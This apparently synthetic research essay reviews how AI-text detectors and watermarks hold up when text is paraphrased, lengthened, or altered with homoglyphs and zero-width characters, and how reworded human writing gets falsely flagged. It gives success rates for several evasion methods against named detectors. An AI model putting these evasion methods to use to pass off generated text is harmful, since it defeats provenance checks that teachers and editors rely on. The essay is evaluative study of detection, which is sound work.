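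A finding that longer texts are easier to detect doesn't show that paraphrasing gives a text away. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2024) found that when people had heavily paraphrased a watermarked text, the watermark became detectable after 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That rate corresponds to a z-score of about 4.3. If γ, the share of green tokens expected by chance, is 0.25, an 800-token text reaches that score with only about 31.5% green tokens. They attribute what survives of the watermark to fragments of the original wording that paraphrases tend to keep. The extra tokens help because they come from a longer watermarked original.

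### Experiments with paraphrased watermarks

A single paraphrase can greatly weaken detection of text of ordinary essay length. Sadasivan and colleagues watermarked news-style passages of about 300 tokens generated by OPT-13B, a 2022 model. Before paraphrasing, the detector caught 99.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

One rewrite by DIPPER lowered this to 80.7%, and one by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot, lowered it to 54.6%. Two rewrites brought it below 50%, and five below 20%. When the watermarked passages were only 50 or 100 tokens long, repeated rewriting left the detector no better than chance. Human raters judged that 70% of DIPPER's repeated rewrites preserved the content well, so ruined text can't explain most of the losses.

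Newer watermarks have the same weakness. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The watermark depends on this routing as well as on green tokens, and paraphrasing disturbs both. After one rewrite by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the detector caught 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another. It flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts paraphrased the same way, so the paraphraser's words rarely trigger the detector.

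Testing passages separately can recover some of the evidence in long texts, because a paraphraser edits some passages heavily and leaves others nearly alone. If 200 tokens of a 1,500-token text keep their 50% share of green tokens and the rest fall to the chance level of 25%, z is only 3.0 over the whole text but 8.2 over those 200 tokens.

*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani, 2026) describes a detector that looks for such pockets. It slides a window along the text, calculates z at each position, and summarises how the values vary. It also measures how much the values change when a model paraphrases the text again. A trained classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the text is watermarked. On texts of 1,500 tokens that had been paraphrased eight times, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.912.

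The detectors that Mansouri and colleagues used for comparison, including Binoculars and RADAR, scored between 0.91 and 0.96 before paraphrasing and between 0.41 and 0.44 after eight rounds. The texts were the same length in both cases, 1,500 tokens, so a lack of words is unlikely to explain the drop. The team also paraphrased the human texts, so any habits the paraphraser added appeared in both groups and couldn't help to separate them. Because the paraphrasers kept each text at roughly its original length, the experiment doesn't test whether added length helps detectors.

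### What happened to texts that grew

The argument that extra length gives a text away is more plausible without a watermark, because a chatbot that pads a text adds its own words, which may look machine-written. Ameen and colleagues found the largest growth in length, the roughly fourfold increase in Gemini's imitations of named authors. But the median score that QuillBot's detector gave the answers fell from 100% before the rewriting to 0% after it.

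Longer rewrites did not get higher detector scores, as they should have if extra length gave them away. The correlation between length and score was −0.01. The correlation between growth and score was −0.11, so the texts that grew most scored very slightly lower. All 24 rewrites in the style of Heather Havrilesky scored 0%, although they had typically grown 7.8-fold. Those in the style of the physicist Brian Greene grew only 2.6-fold and averaged 52%. Ameen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the detector treats measured explanatory prose as machine-like whoever wrote it.

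Gemini sometimes copied from the excerpt in the prompt, so some of the added words weren't its own. In the typical Havrilesky rewrite, 38% of the five-word sequences came from the excerpt. Rewrites that took more than 20% of their sequences from the excerpt scored an average of 1.5%. But copying can't fully explain the low scores, because rewrites with less than 5% copied text still averaged only 15.2%, compared with 67.9% for all the originals.

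The correlations are weak evidence that length is irrelevant, because two-thirds of the rewrites scored exactly 0%, which leaves little variation to correlate with length, and the study used a single detector. The drop in the median score still shows that a fourfold increase in length didn't stop the rewrites from evading that detector. Pangram and GPTZero also missed more than 95% of the abstracts that Undetectable AI lengthened by 27%, which is further evidence against the argument that extra length gives a paraphrased text away.

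Length also does not easily explain Macko and Kopal's own results. The same lengthened paraphrases raised the AUROC of BLOOMZ-3B from 0.678 to 0.849 and lowered that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.800 to 0.707. Detectors do respond to length differently, but Fast-DetectGPT is the one that clearly benefited from longer text in Shill and Nandi's truncation test. It still lost the most AUROC on the paraphrases of the ten detectors in the Central European study, so the loss of signal per word outweighed any gain from the extra words. For BLOOMZ-3B, the gain from the extra words may have been larger than the loss, or length may have played no part and the detector may recognise DeepSeek's style.

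Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment, scoring each paraphrase in full and again after cutting it to the length of its original. Any difference between the two scores would come from the added length. Krishna and colleagues scored only paraphrases cut to a matching length, and Macko and Kopal didn't control length, so neither team made this comparison.

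## What the same changes do to human writing

Most tests of homoglyphs and paraphrasing alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. A detector that reacts only to the alteration can score very well on such a test, because there are no altered human texts for it to misclassify. But people also alter their own writing before submitting it, when they use grammar tools, translate it, copy carelessly from web pages or ask a chatbot to improve the wording.

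### Altering both sides

Two-sided evaluation applies the same change to human and machine texts before comparing them. Shill and Nandi did this in October 2026 with nine detectors and two English collections, RAID and DetectRL. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from each collection, then altered every RAID document in eleven ways and every DetectRL document in seven. They set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on unaltered human text and kept it fixed. Refitting the threshold after every alteration would hide changes in the FPR.

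Each pairing of a detector with an alteration has two AUROCs. One compares altered machine texts with unaltered human texts, as most studies do, and the other compares them with altered human texts. In the first comparison, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 pairings, and 31 of the rises were statistically significant. When the human texts were altered in the same way, none of the 39 showed a significant rise. The table gives some examples, all from RAID except the translation row.

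| Detector and alteration | AUROC, no alteration | AUROC, machine texts altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, zero-width characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Lastde, homoglyphs | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 71% |
| RADAR, round-trip translation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo, DIPPER | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
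| Binoculars, DIPPER | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |

The synonym row shows the opposite effect. Swapping words made both human and AI-generated text look more human, so the usual comparison overstated how much the swaps weakened Binoculars.

A near-perfect AUROC can collapse when the same change raises human scores more than machine scores. On a scale where unaltered human text averages 0 and unaltered machine text averages 1, zero-width characters raised the human average to 2.3 and the machine average to 2.4. Altered machine text therefore scores far above ordinary human writing but hardly differs from human writing with the same invisible characters. The likely reason is again that a language model starts to predict anything that keeps recurring, and these characters interrupted almost every run of three letters.

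On DetectRL, log-likelihood and the similar log-rank method flagged all 1,440 human documents that contained zero-width characters. On RAID, Binoculars flagged 62% of the human documents and 80% of the machine-generated documents with these characters. In an equal mix of the two, only about 56% of Binoculars' flags would be correct, compared with about 99% on unaltered text.

Fast-DetectGPT flagged more altered human texts when Shill and Nandi ran it with better scoring models. With the pair of Falcon-7B models that its developers recommend, its AUROC on unaltered RAID texts rose from 0.828 to 0.854. But this version flagged 23% of human texts with homoglyphs and 99.9% of those with zero-width characters, compared with 1% and 2% for the GPT-Neo version. Shill and Nandi conclude that stronger detectors wrongly flag more human texts. Their figures don't support that as a rule, because the version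 with the smallest GPT-2, the weakest on unaltered text, flagged 70% of the human texts with homoglyphs.

The highest of these rates apply to texts with an invisible character between almost every pair of letters, which few honest writers produce because a program has to insert the characters. None of these studies measured the effect of a few stray characters. Character normalisation also brings log-likelihood's false positive rate on the heavily altered texts from 98% back to 1%. Paraphrasing is a more serious problem for human writers, because no clean-up can reverse it and many people have a model reword their work for ordinary reasons.

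### Human text that a model has reworded

In the table's DIPPER rows, detectors flagged 14% and 20% of paraphrased human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Lighter editing had a similar effect. After a language model polished the human texts in DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and the GPT-Neo version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 13%.

A benchmark by Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separates the origin of a text from its final wording. They started with 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, a third each from BBC news, stories posted on Reddit and general web pages. Four small open models each produced three more versions of every text by writing a new text on the same topic, rewriting the human text, and rewriting their own new text. For both rewrites, the models were prompted to keep the meaning and approximate length, with no mention of detectors. The table gives the share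 of each version flagged at a 1% FPR.

| Version | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% | 66.8% |
| Written by a model, then reworded by it | 78.3% | 83.0% | 64.6% |
| Written by a person, then reworded by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% | 12.2% |

(Two older trained detectors flagged under 3% of every version.)

Perrone and Romano present the bottom row as a loss of detection, with Binoculars falling from 93.5% to 15.1%. But if an essay still counts as a student's own after a chatbot has smoothed the English, the same row shows a false positive rate 15 times the advertised one for Binoculars and 31 times for Fast-DetectGPT.

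The gap between the two reworded versions suggests that some trace of a person's draft survives a model's rewording. Perrone and Romano are cautious about this because the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edit distance in tokens was 0.60 for human texts and 0.35 for machine texts. It is hard to say whether this difference widened or narrowed the gap. A lighter edit of the human texts would leave more human wording and might lower the bottom row further, but a heavier edit of the machine texts might lower the row above it.

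Help from a model can even make human writing look less machine-made. *Who Wrote This?* describes the study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors from 2023 wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by learners of English as AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the text became less predictable and the rate fell to 11.6%.

### Repeated paraphrasing

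If rewording a text once hides its origin slightly, several rounds might hide it completely. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested eleven detectors on a collection built from 16,233 human texts, mostly single sentences. Each detector had to tell apart several pairs of classes, such as human sentences and machine sentences that a model had paraphrased.

On that task the best detector, RADAR, reached an AUROC of 0.63, and the rest stayed close to chance. No detector could distinguish machine sentences paraphrased once from those paraphrased three times, with AUROCs between about 0.49 and 0.53. But RADAR separated untouched human sentences from machine sentences about equally well whether the machine sentences had been paraphrased three times (0.80) or not at all (0.79). It therefore still responded to a model's wording after three rewrites, but only weakly distinguished human originals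 from machine ones.

Zha and colleagues explain this with an area between human and machine text, which they call an intermediate laundering region, where paraphrases end up whether a person or a machine wrote the original. As part of their evidence, they paraphrased 100 human texts ten times and used numerical summaries of the texts to measure how far the meaning drifted. The distance from the human originals grew from 0.085 to 0.134, while the distance from a set of machine texts stayed at about 0.70. That constant distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because machine texts in their other experiment were only about 0.2 away from paraphrased human ones. The much larger figure may simply mean that the two sets of texts dealt with different subjects.

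Whether a reworded text was originally written by a person or by AI made a difference of 68 percentage points for Binoculars in Perrone and Romano's results, but almost none for Zha and colleagues' detectors. Length is a likely reason for the discrepancy, since the reworded texts in *ARB* averaged over 200 words and a single sentence gives a detector very little evidence.

### Whose text it is

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023) applies to paraphrasing the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. The researchers had ChatGPT and three other paraphrasers reword texts by people and by six language models up to three times, and trained classifiers to name the author from the seven candidates.

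The best authorship classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on the original texts. After one ChatGPT paraphrase, the score fell by 57% when the researchers counted the original writer as the correct author, but by only 7% when they counted ChatGPT. Second and third paraphrases changed little. Paraphrasing changed the texts' style much more than their content, mostly by making it more like ChatGPT's.

The classifier does better when ChatGPT is treated as the author, but this does not prove that it is, because the classifier learned style and its predictions naturally favor whoever last chose the words. The pattern did not hold when Tripto and colleagues tested only whether a text was human or machine-written. On paraphrased news articles, the same type of classifier scored 0.83 when the original writer was treated as the author and 0.60 when the paraphraser was. On informal explanations from Reddit,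 it scored 0.51 and 0.88 respectively. Tripto and colleagues conclude that authorship should depend on the task, with the original writer keeping it where ideas matter most, as in a scientific paper, and the paraphraser taking it where style does.

Copyright law and literary theory offer no ready answer either. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) points out that they work with different conceptions of an author, and asks whether anyone needs to separate human from machine texts at all. Universities and newspapers need to, at least while they have rules about AI writing, and they can judge a reworded essay by its wording, its ideas or how it was produced.

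An advantage of judging authorship by wording is that all the evidence is on the page. This approach also suits work where the wording is what the reader is paying for or the teacher is marking, such as a short story or a language exam. By this standard, the reworded essay is entirely or mostly the machine's work.

One objection to AI detectors is that they treat very different conduct alike. *IDEALENS*, a 2026 study of AI-generated ideas, includes a test on student essays that a language model had either lightly corrected or fully rewritten without changing the content. The commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of the lightly corrected essays and 94.3% of the rewritten ones. A student who asked only for her mistakes to be fixed would often get the same verdict as one who had the whole essay generated. Someone who takes an argument from a chatbot and writes it out in their own words,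 meanwhile, can go undetected.

In August 2026, Pangram rated a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, the editor in charge, defended the article, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. By that reasoning, a person's essay still counts as human writing after a model rewords it.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, tried to build a detector for this standard. A language model reduces each document to an outline of what the writer decided to say, and a classifier then labels the document from the outline alone. They trained the classifier on outlines of web documents that Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI, on the assumption that the words and ideas in these documents come from the same source. Across 12 test sets in which a model had reworded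 human text, IDEALENS classified 94.7% of the documents as human, while Pangram 4 classified 43.8% as human. IDEALENS flagged 0.5% of the student essays after light correction and 2.6% after a full rewrite.

In another test, seventeen computer science students and staff wrote 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without having read the originals. IDEALENS flagged 68% of these human-written stories as AI, and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. Most of the stories that IDEALENS classified as human contained fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details.

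The main difficulty is that a writer who takes an outline from a chatbot and fills it with their own inventions has contributed ideas too, but a program with only two labels can't represent that mix. IDEALENS also can't observe where an idea came from. It looks for habits such as claiming more than the evidence supports or giving details that would fit any similar subject, and people can have those habits too. These habits seem rare in ordinary prose, since IDEALENS flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT, but that result is weak evidence about 30 students answering the same set question. IDEALENS gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's article were AI-generated, contradicting Gigot. Rajendhran and colleagues note that this is a prediction, not evidence of how he wrote the piece, and that Gigot offered no such evidence either.

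**Process.** The remaining option is to ask what actually happened during the writing. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people as they wrote more than 350 texts, most of them with a language model's help, and logged every edit and prompt. From the logs they labelled each token as human, AI or mixed, where mixed covers cases such as a person's words that the model corrected. A document then counts as AI-generated if

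AI tokens / all tokens ≥ τ

where τ is a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Take an essay of 400 tokens with 100 from the model, 100 mixed and 200 from the student. The AI share is 0.25, so the essay is AI-generated if τ is 0.2 and human if τ is 0.5.

This definition gives no clear answer for a fully reworded essay. If the log records the rewording as a correction of the student's text, all 400 tokens are mixed, the AI share is zero, and the essay is human at any cut-off above zero. If the log records the new sentences as the model's output, the share is 1 and the essay is AI-generated at every cut-off. Even with a complete record of the process, the label therefore depends on how the labelling rule was written. Dycke and colleagues argue more generally that the same text with the same history can be acceptable under one definition and unacceptable under another.

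There is also a practical objection, because most essays arrive without a log of how they were written. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a writing tool that shows AI suggestions in grey until the writer accepts them, after which they look like the rest of the document. The tool's log still records which text the AI suggested, but only for work done inside the tool. If a student reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in by hand, the log won't show where it came from.

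Some researchers propose replacing the single label. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies texts by degree of AI involvement and separates surface polishing from reorganising an argument. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) would describe the AI's part in each passage under six headings, including who controlled the text and with what intent. Under either scheme the reworded essay would count as mixed, which is surely the most accurate of the three answers, but it is the least useful to a disciplinary panel deciding whether the student broke a rule, unless the rule specifies how much mixing is allowed.

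### When a teacher or editor finds something

If a teacher finds Cyrillic letters in dozens of English words in an essay, a detector score for that copy is almost useless, whether high or low. The same substitution led Lastde to flag 71% of human texts as AI-generated and Binoculars to flag almost none. The teacher should instead score a normalised copy and ask the student about the characters separately.

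A high score on a clean essay is harder to handle. A result of "98% AI-generated" may be a probability, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score shown as a percentage. *Who Wrote This?* also separates three things that people tend to confuse: whether a text resembles machine prose, what process produced it, and whether a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. A detector measures resemblance, but an accusation of misconduct usually concerns one of the other two.

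Suppose a class submits 100 essays. A model wrote 10, students wrote 30 and had a chatbot reword them to tidy the English, and students wrote the other 60 without help. Going by Perrone and Romano's figures, if the essays resemble the texts in *ARB*, Fast-DetectGPT would flag about 9 of the generated essays, 9 of the reworded ones and perhaps 1 of the rest. Nearly half of the flagged students would have written their own essay before having it reworded. Binoculars would do somewhat better, flagging about 9 generated essays and 4 or 5 reworded ones.

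Whether those reworded essays break the rules depends on what the teacher told the class beforehand. If the rule was "no AI in the final wording", most of the flags are right, but both detectors would miss most of the students who broke it. If the rule was that the argument must be the student's own, about half of Fast-DetectGPT's flags are wrong, and lowering the threshold would make this worse.

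A detector has only the finished text, but a teacher can also talk to the student, ask why the second paragraph comes before the third, and follow up on the answer. Drafts and version histories help too, though autotyping tools can fake some of them. An editor can question a contributor in much the same way, and this is easier before publication than after. Gigot's defence of the Druckenmiller article would have been much stronger with a page of notes, or the chat itself, to show which arguments originated with Druckenmiller.
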